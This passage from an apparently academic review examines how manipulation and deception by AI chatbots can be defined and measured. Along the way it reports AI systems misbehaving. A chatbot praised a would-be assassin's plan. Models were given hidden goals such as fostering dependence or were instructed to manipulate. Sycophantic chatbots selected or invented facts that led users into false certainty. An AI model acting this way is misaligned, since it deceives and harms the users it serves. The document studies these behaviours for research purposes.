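Even a definition that concerns belief may not need Bayes' rule. *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) represents a conversation as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. Each speaker believes an argument, disbelieves it or does neither, and simple rules update these attitudes. For instance, if a person believes one argument, believes that it attacks a second, and believes in no support for the second, she will disbelieve the second at the next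 step. A dialogue counts as successful manipulation if a belief changes and the speaker both intended the change and concealed something relevant.

One formal model of manipulation has been applied to the case of a man who received nine years in prison for trying to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. A chatbot had told him that his plan was wise and, when he asked why, that he was well trained. The model gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1. The strength of the man's plan rises from 0.2 to 0.8 when he accepts the praise, falls to 0.4 when he asks for a reason, and returns to 0.8 after the answer. A formula calculates these strengths from an argument's starting score and the arguments for and against it. Although they look like credences, they have no connection with the odds at which he would bet. The model requires as input which arguments he believed and what the chatbot intended,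 but it sets no standard for how far his belief should have moved.

A standard that concerns only the direction of a belief change could also work without numbers. If the evidence supports statement A and the resident becomes less confident of it, she has moved the wrong way. But in most persuasion experiments, people move towards the side the chatbot argues for. If the chatbot has offered some evidence for that side, they have moved in the right direction, and the only dispute is over how far they should have moved.

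Other people have imprecise credences. For example, a resident might buy a €100 ticket on statement A only below €30 and sell it only above €70. We can model her credence as a range from 0.3 to 0.7 and update each value in it by Bayes' rule. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 then gives a rational benchmark that runs from 0.56 to 0.875, and a final credence of 0.90 lies above it. If experts also disagree about the evidence and put its ratio anywhere from 2 to 4, the benchmark widens to between 0.46 and 0.903, and 0.90 falls just inside. The definition still works with ranges, but it classifies fewer chatbots as manipulative, and the experimenter has to ask each participant for two numbers instead of one.

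Belief can also be defined by action. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition on which an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement is false. Because the definition refers only to behaviour, it applies to a computer program as easily as to a person.

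The main example is a game between a signaller and a potential attacker. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat, and the attacker sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The attacker gains 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller gains 2 points for being left alone, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. Its best policy is to defend whether it is strong or weak, and the attacker's best reply is to attack only if it sees a retreat.

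When the signaller is weak, the attacker leaves it alone, just as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. By the action-based definition, the attacker therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller has deceived the attacker, because the signaller intentionally caused the decision and didn't share the belief. But a signaller who always defends reveals nothing by defending, so the attacker's credence that the signaller is strong should stay at 0.9, and nothing in the game requires it to change. Under this definition, then, the attacker can be deceived while being no more confident than its evidence warrants.

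The definition needs the attacker's actual choice and the choices it would have made if it had seen the truth. With these payoffs, sparing the signaller is better whenever the attacker's credence that the signaller is strong is above 0.5, so the choice doesn't show whether that credence is 0.55 or 0.95. In the tram case, an experimenter would record whether the resident signs a petition for the line, and find out what she would do if she knew statement A was true and if she knew it was false. If she would sign in both cases, her signature doesn't show what she believes about traffic.

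### The expected credence in Bayesian persuasion

Economists have studied persuasion of people who make no mistakes with probabilities. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if hers reaches 0.5. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, and must report the result honestly. His best investigation always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 if he is innocent. This gives

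P(result points to guilt) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(guilty, given that result) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. Without an investigation, she would convict nobody.

Her average credence doesn't change. She ends at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. This holds for any investigation. If μ₀ is the credence before the evidence, each μ is a credence that the evidence might produce, and τ(μ) is the probability of ending there, then

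Σ τ(μ) × μ = μ₀

The proof multiplies the probability of each result by the credence in guilt after that result, which gives the probability that the result and guilt occur together. Adding these up over all results gives the prior probability of guilt. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction, so the prosecutor can produce any spread of credences whose average equals that prior.

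An experimenter would thus find a persuasive effect of 60 percentage points by recording verdicts, but an average effect of zero by recording credences. The prosecutor gains because the verdict changes from acquittal to conviction when the judge's credence reaches 0.5. If the judge instead imposed a fine in proportion to her credence, the average fine would be the same whatever the prosecutor investigated.

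The result suggests a test for AI persuasion. If participants update correctly, evidence should raise some credences and lower others, and the average shift should be zero. If a chatbot raised the average by 10 points, that would indicate a mistake somewhere. The test is attractive because it doesn't require estimating a likelihood ratio, but it rests on several assumptions that most experiments violate.

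The average has to cover true and false statements in the proportions that participants expect. When the defendant is guilty, the judge's credence always rises from 0.3 to 0.5. When he is innocent, it ends at 3/7 × 0.5, or about 0.21, on average. The overall average is 0.3 only when both cases are included in the proportions she expects. An experiment about a single true statement should therefore find an upward shift if the evidence is informative. To apply the test, a researcher could collect many resolvable statements to which participants give a credence of 0.5, half of them true.

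The prosecutor and the judge also start from the same credence. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the theory to people who start from different ones. Suppose an engineer gives statement A a credence of 0.8 and the resident gives it 0.5. The engineer should expect full disclosure of the facts to raise the resident's credence to 0.8 on average, because he thinks it will end at 1 with probability 0.8 and at 0 with probability 0.2. The resident expects it to average 0.5. She would therefore regard an average rise to 0.8 as suspicious, although the engineer would expect it from honest evidence.

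Finally, the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose, and the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal the result. Participants in an experiment, however, may not know the chatbot's instructions, and the chatbot can leave studies out or invent them. A resident who mistakes an advocate for a neutral adviser will tend to move towards the advocate's side even if she calculates perfectly.

Passing the test doesn't show that the persuader isn't manipulative, either. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) considers a persuader who affects which memories a person recalls. In the simplest version, the person has one memory relevant to a claim, and it points the right way with a known probability, here 0.8. Suppose he would normally recall it 60% of the time. The persuader raises this to 90% if the memory favours the claim and lowers it to 30% if it doesn't. The person knows this and corrects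 for it, so if he recalls nothing, he suspects that his memory is unfavourable.

| What he recalls | Probability without manipulation | Credence without manipulation | Probability with manipulation | Credence with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable memory | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| An unfavourable memory | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.275 |

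The average credence is 0.5 with or without manipulation, but the share of people at 0.80 rises from 30% to 45%. That could be enough for someone who needs only confident supporters, such as the seller of an expensive product. Leung also proves that aggressive enough manipulation can make people with many memories almost certain of something false, again without changing the average.

### People who misapply Bayes' rule

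Real people make mistakes with probabilities. de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, work out what a persuader can achieve if the mistakes are systematic. They assume that whenever Bayes' rule would lead to a credence ν, the person ends at D(ν) instead. The distortion function D may depend on where she started, but not on how the persuader arranged the evidence. If D is invertible, the condition on the average becomes

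Σ τ(μ) × D⁻¹(μ) = μ₀

In words, a researcher who undoes the distortion of each final credence will find that the corrected credences average out to the starting one.

The rules they cover include a model by the economist David Grether, in which a person raises her initial odds to one power and the likelihood ratio to another. Suppose the resident leaves her initial odds unchanged and squares every likelihood ratio. Evidence with a ratio of 3 then moves her credence from 0.5 to 0.90, as if the ratio were 9. This is the same excess as in the example at the start of the section, and it would have occurred no matter who showed her the evidence. To distinguish her own distortion from the chatbot's influence, an experimenter would have to measure D separately, by asking for her credences before and after she sees evidence of known strength that nobody is using to persuade her.

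A test based on the resident's average credence can miss this error, depending on the evidence. If the evidence is equally likely to warrant a credence of 0.75 or 0.25, she ends at 0.90 or 0.10, and her average is still 0.5, so the test misses the error. If the evidence warrants 0.75 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, the same error raises her average to 0.6, and the test detects it.

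People who depart further from Bayes' rule are also not necessarily easier to manipulate. Someone who adopts any suggested belief ignores the rule and is the easiest person to persuade, but someone who never changes her mind ignores it too and is the hardest. De Clippel and Zhang prove that for any two rules of this kind with invertible distortions, Bayes' rule included, which one makes people easier to persuade depends on the persuasion problem. In one of their applications, a customer with a bias against a product can be better off on average than an unbiased one.

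People often change their minds too little. A simple model of this, conservative updating, places the final credence between the initial credence μ₀ and the correct one μ:

final credence = α × μ₀ + (1 − α) × μ

With α = 0.4, the resident would go from 0.5 to 0.65 when the evidence warranted 0.75. Azrieli and Das (2026) point out in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that the average of such credences after a single message still equals the initial credence, so the test on the average would again detect no problem.

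They show that this changes when the persuader can send several messages, as a chatbot does. Suppose α = 0.5 and a resident starts at 0.5. The chatbot shows her conclusive evidence about a statement that is true with probability 0.5. Evidence that it is true moves her to 0.75, and evidence that it is false moves her to 0.25. In the first case, the chatbot presents conclusive evidence again, which moves her to 0.875. In the second, it changes the subject. Her average credence is now 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5625, although she has seen nothing false. A perfect Bayesian would have moved to 1 or 0 after the first message, so repetition would have had no effect. A slow updater who seems hard to persuade in one exchange may therefore be persuadable by a chatbot that chooses which points to repeat.

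### Movement and distance from the truth

Computer scientists have proposed measures of deception that use beliefs but no likelihood ratios. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, compare two of them. They break the subject of a conversation into separate facts, such as whether a house has a garage, and write φ for the list of true answers (1 for yes, 0 for no) and b for the listener's credences. After *n* messages from the speaker,

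deceptive regret = (1/n) × Σ |bₜ − bₜ₋₁|

belief misalignment = (1/n) × (|φ − bₙ| − |φ − b₀|)

where the bars mean that the differences are added up over all the facts without regard to sign. Deceptive regret is thus the average distance that each message moved the listener, in any direction. Belief misalignment is the change in her distance from the truth.

| What happens to a buyer's credence that the house has a garage | Deceptive regret | Belief misalignment |
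|---|---|---|
| One message raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, and there is a garage | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| One message raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, and there is no garage | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One message raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, a second returns it to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Because deceptive regret counts belief changes in any direction, a teacher who corrects many errors would score as highly deceptive. Belief misalignment avoids this problem, but it requires the true answers, so it works only for statements whose truth can be determined.

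How far a belief is from the truth is also different from how far it goes beyond the evidence. Suppose the chatbot shows the resident a sound traffic study, her credence in statement A rises from 0.5 to 0.75 as it should, and the tram then fails to cut traffic. Belief misalignment is 0.25, although the chatbot was honest and she made no mistake. If the chatbot had invented the study and the tram had succeeded, the score would have been −0.25, the same as if the study had been real. Over many conversations, honest evidence should bring people closer to the truth more often than not, so averages are more informative than single scores.

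In these experiments, language models played both the speaker and the listener in tasks such as selling a house or asking for a charitable donation, and a separate language model read the dialogue and estimated the listener's credences. The only human participants were twenty annotators, who rated how deceptive the speaker seemed in 60 dialogues on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated at 0.788 with belief misalignment, 0.738 with deceptive regret and 0.609 with a count of false statements. Belief misalignment had the highest correlation, but by a narrow margin given the number of dialogues. These results show that the scores resemble people's impressions of deceit, but not that a human buyer would have ended up with the credences the model attributed to the listener.

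In decision theory, "regret" usually means the value a person loses by choosing worse than she could have. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) uses the word this way for a game in which a deceiver plants false beliefs. The victim's regret is the difference between her decision and that of a more sophisticated player who can see through the deceiver. Calculating regret therefore requires payoffs as well as beliefs. A buyer without a car may be entirely wrong about the garage and lose nothing, so her regret would be 0 even with a belief misalignment of 0.4.

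### True facts that mislead a perfect reasoner

A persuader can mislead without saying anything false. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, study a version of this in which the chatbot is merely sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with whatever the user says, and has no goal of persuading anyone.

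Their simulated user starts with a credence of 0.5 in a statement that is true. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random according to her current credence. The chatbot then looks at two new facts. Each fact supports the statement with probability 3/5; if the statement were false, that probability would be 2/5. With probability π the chatbot responds sycophantically, picking the reply that most supports the opinion she voiced. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. She then updates her credence by Bayes' rule. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and recorded how often the user became at least 99% confident that the statement was false.

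A naive user assumes that the chatbot picks its facts at random, so she gives each a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for or against the statement. To become 99% confident that the statement is false, she has to hear 12 more facts against it than for it (1.5¹² is about 130, while 1.5¹¹ is only about 86). This rarely happens with an impartial chatbot, which reports a fact against the statement 40% of the time.

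Now let the chatbot be fully sycophantic but restricted to true facts. If the user has just voiced the false opinion, it can report a supporting fact unless both facts go against her, which happens with probability 0.6² = 0.36. She therefore hears support for the falsehood 64% of the time. If she has voiced the true opinion, she hears support for the falsehood only when both facts favour it, with probability 0.4² = 0.16. For a user whose credence in the falsehood is *q*, the chance that the next fact favours the falsehood is

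0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

At *q* = 0.5 this is 0.40, the same as with an impartial chatbot, but it rises above 0.5 once *q* exceeds about 0.71. A user who reaches that point through bad luck is more likely to go further wrong than to recover.

The simulations support this. False certainty was significantly more common with truthful sycophants than with an impartial chatbot, even at π = 0.1, and became more common as π rose. Sycophants that could also invent facts caused it more often, and at π = 1, half of their users became certain of the falsehood.

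The naive user applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to a wrong assumption about the chatbot. Whether her beliefs exceeded the evidence depends on what counts as the evidence. If only the facts count, the correct likelihood ratio for each fact was 1.5, which is the ratio she used. But if she had known that a fully sycophantic chatbot chose the facts, she should have given an agreeable fact a ratio of 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3, and a disagreeable one 0.36/0.16, or 2.25.

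Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated an informed user, who knows how the chatbot chooses its replies. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then estimates both π and whether the statement is true. She did much better because she learned to discount a chatbot that always agreed with her. Yet sycophancy still made false certainty significantly more common, for π from 0.1 to 0.5 if the chatbot could invent facts and from 0.2 upwards if it could not. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths mislead her more than invented facts because the selection is harder to detect.

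Bayes' rule limits how often this can happen. If someone starts at 0.5 and understands how her information reaches her, the probability that she becomes 99% confident of a falsehood is at most 1/99, or about 1%, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. The risk to each informed user is therefore small, but Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

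These simulations don't measure how often real users go wrong, but they show that influence can be harmful even when a person's credence matches the rational benchmark. The informed user's credence matches it after every message, so a definition of manipulation as excess belief change would never classify her chatbot as manipulative. A definition could account for the chatbot's selection of facts by comparing her with a user who received randomly chosen facts, but it would still need credences, along with a record of the facts the chatbot left out.

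### Inputs by definition

In the table below, "before and after" refers to the conversation with the persuader.

| Definition or measure | Source | Needed about the person | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess over the evidence | The three-premise argument | Credences before and after | Likelihood ratio of the evidence |
| Incentive | Carroll and colleagues, 2023 | Nothing | How the system was trained |
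| Intent | Carroll and colleagues, 2023 | Nothing | The system's own expectations and objective |
| Covertness | Carroll and colleagues, 2023 | Awareness of the influence | How the system exerts its influence |
| Harm | Carroll and colleagues, 2023 | Welfare | What would have happened otherwise |
| Change of preferences | Carroll and colleagues, 2024 | Utilities before and after | A decision about whose utilities count |
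| Manipulation in an argument network | Brännström and colleagues | Which arguments she believes | The speaker's intentions and what the speaker concealed |
| Deception with action-based belief | Sahbane and colleagues | Her choice, and her choices had she known the truth | The truth, and the deceiver's intentions and belief |
| Zero average shift | Kamenica and Gentzkow | Credences before and after, over many statements | Shared starting credences, a known and honestly reported source of evidence |
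| Distorted updating | de Clippel and Zhang | Credences and her distortion function | Likelihood ratio of the evidence |
| Deceptive regret | Abdulhai and colleagues | Credences after every message | Nothing |
| Belief misalignment | Abdulhai and colleagues | Credences before and after | The truth |
| Regret in decision theory | *ℵ-IPOMDP* | Beliefs, choices and payoffs | The choice of a better-informed player |
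| False certainty | Chandra and colleagues | Whether her credence in a falsehood reaches 0.99 | The truth, and a comparison with an impartial source |

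## What studies of AI persuasion ask people to report

To apply a definition that compares a change of mind with the evidence for it, researchers need each participant's credence before and after the conversation. In four large experiments on AI persuasion, participants gave a number from 0 to 100 both times, but the questions differed so much that a 10-point rise means something different in each experiment.

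### Support for a policy

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of the four. Across three studies, 42,357 UK adults took part a total of 76,977 times, and chatbots argued for one of 707 political positions. The main text describes the outcome as participants' level of agreement with written statements, but the supplement shows that they answered three questions. Participants read a policy, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. They marked how far they supported it, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and how far they agreed that "This policy would be a bad idea" and that "This policy would have good consequences". The researchers reversed the "bad idea" score so that a high score always meant support, then combined the three answers.

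All three questions are evaluative, so "attitude" seems the right word for the result. The question about consequences comes closest to a question of fact, but whether consequences are good depends on a person's values. The questionnaire later included a reminder of participants' initial "overall preference" and a request to explain any change in their attitude.

The combined score also doesn't show which answer changed. Suppose a participant marks 60 for support, 40 for "bad idea" and 60 for "good consequences", which gives an average of 60 once "bad idea" is reverse-scored. Her average rises to 70 whether a chatbot raises only the last mark, to 90, or moves all three answers 10 points toward support.

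The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, raised support by 11.8 points compared with the control group. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 raised support by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model raised it by 3.6 points more than the message did. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Chatbots persuaded people most when they were instructed to supply facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more support. People seem to have updated on the evidence, but the experiment can't show whether they updated as much as it warranted. Fact-checkers and a language model graded the claims, but the researchers didn't ask participants whether they believed them. In the conditions that the researchers predicted would persuade most, the average effect was 15.9 points, and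 30% of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate and so didn't warrant belief.

Election experiments raise the same difficulty. Lin and colleagues (2025) used chatbots to persuade voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, and Akbulut and colleagues report that the chatbots persuaded effectively by using relevant facts and evidence. But support for a candidate is an attitude, even if a voter bases it on facts.

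### Confidence that a statement is true

Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked for something much closer to a credence. They measured how confident participants were that a claim about what happened was true, rather than how much they agreed with a claim about what anyone should do. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated it in response to "Please indicate your level of confidence that this statement is true". The scale ran from 0 ("Definitely False") through 25 ("Probably False"), 50 ("Uncertain") and 75 ("Probably True") to 100 ("Definitely True").

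The analysis covered 2,190 Americans in two studies and left out anyone who had rated their theory below 50. After three rounds of conversation with a chatbot that argued against the theory, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, the researchers asked again after ten days and two months and found no significant change since the conversation.

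When a study selects people with high first ratings, some of them will have rated their belief unusually high by chance, and their second rating will tend to be lower whatever the chatbot does. This mattered little, because belief fell by only about 1% and 3% of its starting level in the control groups, compared with 21% and 19% in the treatment groups.

Costello and colleagues report that 27.4% of the treatment group in the first study became uncertain about their theory, compared with 2.4% of the control group. They counted everyone whose second rating was below 50. The scale's labels put "uncertain" at 50 and "Probably False" at 25, so some of these people were no longer uncertain but leaned towards thinking the theory false.

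Because the statements are factual, the researchers could also check whether the chatbot moved people towards the truth. About 1.2% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly. It rose by an estimated 6.5 points, but the group was so small that the 95% confidence interval ran from −39 to 52. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims in sample conversations and rated 127 true.

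The answers may still differ from credences. A participant who thinks her theory 90% likely might choose 75 because its label, "Probably True", describes her view well. Participants were not paid for accuracy, and most of the theories could not have been settled in time to pay them. Still, this experiment comes closest of the four to measuring the probabilities used in Bayes' rule.

In a 2026 paper, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. If a theory is false, a researcher can tell that a move towards "true" on a scale from false to true is a change for the worse, but can't judge a change in support for a policy in the same way.

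### Separate sliders for belief and confidence

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that give everyday advice while pursuing a hidden goal. They paid 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom a flat $12 an hour to ask GPT-4o about matters such as loneliness, investing or data privacy. In four of the six conditions, the chatbot had a hidden goal, either harmful, such as making the user dependent on it, or beneficial. The study and its dataset are called PUPPET.

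Before and after the conversation, participants answered the question "To what extent do you believe this statement?" on a scale from 0 ("Strongly disagree / definitely false") to 100 ("Strongly agree / definitely true"). They rated their confidence in their belief on a separate slider, from "Not at all confident" to "Extremely confident".

Each end of the belief slider thus has two meanings, and a participant may accept one but not the other. One of the statements was "Overworking can improve life outcomes". A participant might think this is definitely true, since overwork sometimes leads to promotion, but strongly disagree with it as advice. She has to decide which half of the label to follow, and the conversation could change that decision without changing either opinion.

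The word "can" also makes statements ambiguous. "AI can provide emotional or mental health support" is almost certainly true if one comforting conversation is enough, but much more doubtful if the support has to match a therapist's. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that participants may read the statements differently, and regard this as realistic because manipulation outside the laboratory also targets ambiguous beliefs. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of influence, but nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for a statement without first deciding what it means.

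The confidence slider doesn't supply the missing probability. If the belief slider recorded a credence, a participant who marked 100 for belief and 30 for confidence would be both certain and unsure of the statement. Her answers make sense if the belief slider records agreement, or if the confidence slider records how likely she is to change her mind. Multiplying the two answers doesn't give a credence either. If she marked 80 for belief and 50 for confidence, the result would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, which is below one half even though she leans towards thinking the statement true.

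Shen and colleagues also asked language models to predict participants' second belief mark. The instructions described 0 as complete disagreement, 50 as neutral or uncertain and 100 as complete agreement. They no longer mentioned truth or falsity at the ends of the scale, so the models were asked to predict agreement. The models' predicted shifts had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones.

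Participants' belief marks moved by 15.7 points on average, ignoring direction, but movements up and down largely cancelled out. The reported effect size of 0.148 standard deviations, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, implies a net shift of only about 3 points. The 15.7-point figure is hard to interpret because careless marking adds to it. If nobody changed their mind but each mark contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, a participant's two marks would still differ by an average of 2 × 10/√π, or about 11 points.

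Comparing conditions avoids this problem, since careless marking should be equally common in all of them. When the chatbot had a harmful goal, the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief were about twice as high. So the hidden goal influenced people, but the sliders don't show how much of that influence was on what people thought was true.

### A policy, a portfolio and a supplement

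Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They used the word "belief" for three quite different answers:

- In the public policy experiments (3,603 people), belief was support for a policy, such as allowing the police to use live facial recognition in public spaces.
- In the finance experiments (3,309 people), it was the share of a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, that a participant would put into one of two funds.
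- In the health experiments (3,189 people), it was a preference between two food supplements.

The policy answers are attitudes, like those Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The supplement answers are attitudes too, although they might seem to be judgments of fact. One sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% of them groggy the next morning. The other took 60 to 90 minutes and had few side effects. Two participants could believe all of this and still prefer different tablets, for example if only one of them had to drive to work at six in the morning.

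The finance question looks more promising, since participants had to divide the money to maximise profit over five years, so their answers should depend on how they expected the funds to perform. But their answers also depend on how they feel about risk, because the advertised returns varied much more for one fund than for the other. In the British and American version, the steady fund gained about 8% in a good year and lost about 2% in a bad one, while the risky fund gained or lost 25% or more.

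Suppose, to keep the calculation simple, that an investor looks one year ahead, expects both funds to have a good year together with probability *p*, and takes the returns as exactly 8%, −2%, 25% and −25%. The expected returns in percent are

steady fund: 8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2

risky fund: 25p − 25(1 − p) = 50p − 25

The risky fund has the higher expected return if *p* is above 0.575. Someone who cares only about expected profit would therefore put everything into the steady fund at a credence of 0.57 and everything into the risky fund at 0.58. She would have no reason to split the money unless the two expected returns were equal.

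People who dislike risk do split it. Economists often describe a cautious investor as someone who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, so that a given sum matters less to her the more she has. If she puts a share *x* of her money into the risky fund, she maximises

p × ln(1.08 + 0.17x) + (1 − p) × ln(0.98 − 0.23x)

At *p* = 0.65, the best share is about 55%. For an investor with twice this risk aversion, a standard formula gives about 16%. Three people with the same credence of 0.65 would therefore put 100%, 55% and 16% of their money into the risky fund.

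A chatbot could move the most cautious of them from 16% to 55% by making her more willing to take risks, without changing what she expects the funds to do. The researchers would record that it had flipped her belief. A list of statistical tests in the study's appendix labels the finance outcomes "risk preference", which describes this case better. The researchers did ask about participants' attitudes to financial risk, but only after the conversation, which may have changed those attitudes.

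### Flipped and strengthened beliefs

Akbulut and colleagues sorted participants by their first answer and asked a yes-or-no question about the second, instead of reporting average shifts in points.

If a participant started on the side opposed to the chatbot's goal, researchers checked whether her belief flipped, meaning it crossed the midpoint of 50. When the chatbot argued for a policy, a move from 49 to 51 counted as a flip, but a move from 5 to 49 did not, even though the participant had given up almost all her opposition.

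If these marks were credences, the rule would be a poor measure of how strong the influence was. Going from 0.49 to 0.51 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.08, while going from 0.05 to 0.49 takes a ratio of about 18. The midpoint does matter for some purposes, such as a referendum, where a voter who moves from 49 to 51 may change her vote but one who moves from 5 to 49 may not.

If a participant started at 50 or on the chatbot's side, the question was whether her belief was strengthened. This required a move of at least half the distance from her first mark to the end of the scale, so from 50 she had to reach 75, and from 90 only 95. The rule looks uneven in points, but it would be fairly even if the marks were credences. Moving from *p* to halfway between *p* and 1 takes a likelihood ratio of

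[(1 + p)/(1 − p)] / [p/(1 − p)] = 1 + 1/p

This is 3 for someone who starts at 0.50 and 2.1 for someone who starts at 0.90. Unlike the flip rule, the strengthening rule therefore sets a similar standard of evidence for everyone.

The researchers compared these outcomes with those of a control group that read one-sided information cards. In the finance experiments, a chatbot instructed to use manipulative tactics flipped 327 of the 502 participants who started on the other side (65%), and the cards flipped 153 of 435 (35%). Flips were therefore slightly less than twice as common with the chatbot. The odds of a flip were 327/175 = 1.87 with the chatbot and 153/282 = 0.54 with the cards, which gives an odds ratio of 3.44. Readers may mistake this for the ratio of the shares and conclude that flips were more than three times as common.

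The same chatbot did less well in the policy experiments, where the odds ratio for flips was 2.10, and in the health experiments, where it was 1.42. Part of the difference comes from the cards. The health cards were written as reviews by other users and strengthened the preferences of 58% of eligible participants. The finance cards, written as analysts' opinions, did this for only 17%, so the finance chatbot was being compared with much weaker cards.

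The researchers gave a second version of the chatbot a hidden goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive. In the policy experiments, 8.8% of its messages contained a manipulative tactic such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 30.3% for the version told to manipulate. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they flipped or strengthened people's views. A high rate of flips therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot is manipulative, which is why the researchers call the outcome "persuasive efficacy".

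### The outcome questions compared

None of these experiments paid participants for the accuracy of the marks in the table. The results for Akbulut and colleagues come from the version that instructed the AI to manipulate.

| Experiment | What participants marked | Marks at 0 and 100 | Participants | Main result | What the mark measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Three opinions of a policy | Opposition and support | 76,977 | Up to 11.8 points for a standard model | Attitude |
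| Costello and colleagues | Confidence that a conspiracy theory is true | "Definitely False" and "Definitely True" | 2,190 | Falls of 16.8 and 12.3 points | Approximate credence |
| Shen and colleagues | Belief in a general statement | Disagree or false, and agree or true | 1,035 | 15.7 points in either direction, about 3 net | A mixture of agreement and credence |
| Akbulut and colleagues, policy | Position on a policy | Opposition and support | 3,603 | Odds ratio for flips 2.10 | Attitude |
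| Akbulut and colleagues, finance | Division of money between two funds | All in one fund and all in the other | 3,309 | Odds ratio for flips 3.44 | Expectations and attitude to risk |
| Akbulut and colleagues, health | Choice between two supplements | Complete preference for either | 3,189 | Odds ratio for flips 1.42 | Attitude |

### Questions with right answers

A quiz avoids some of these difficulties. Schoenegger and colleagues used one, in which participants could earn money, to compare language models with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues cite the study as showing that AI can be more persuasive than such people.

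When a question has a right answer, a researcher can see whether persuasion helped or harmed. Suppose 70% of participants answer a question correctly on their own, and only 55% do so after a chatbot has argued for a wrong answer. The chatbot has misled at least some of them, and we can conclude this without a likelihood ratio or a theory of what agreement means. Paying participants for correct answers also gives them a reason to set aside their loyalties and say what they think is true.

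However, a chosen answer, like the attacker's choice in the game with the signaller, shows only that a credence was high enough to lead to that choice. A participant who wants to earn as much as possible picks the answer she thinks most probable, so with four options her credence in it could be only slightly above 0.25. To learn more, the researcher has to ask for the probability itself and reward an honest answer. "How people answer probability questions in practice" describes an experiment that does this.

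Researchers who study persuasion about policies could also ask factual questions, because arguments about policies contain checkable claims. For example, Akbulut and colleagues showed American participants a card citing an official estimate that work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, would leave millions without insurance. They could have asked participants how likely they thought this was, as well as whether they supported the requirements. They could then have distinguished participants who doubted the estimate from those who accepted it but supported the requirements anyway.

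### Petitions, donations and stakes

People can easily say they have changed their minds when they haven't, so a change in what they do may seem better evidence. Akbulut and colleagues offered participants two actions in each domain, one that was free and one that seemed to cost them part of a bonus.

| Action | After reading the cards | After talking with the chatbot told to manipulate | After talking with the other chatbot |
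|---|---|---|---|
| Donating to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staking a bonus on one's own portfolio | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Asking to see a financial adviser | 17% | 20% | 19% |
| Paying for a trial of the supplement | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Asking to see a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |

Only the differences in staking a bonus were statistically significant. The researchers also invited participants in the policy experiments to sign a petition, and both chatbots had a significant effect on whether they signed. Among participants who used the chatbot that had no instruction to manipulate, 39% signed, compared with 34% of those who read the cards.

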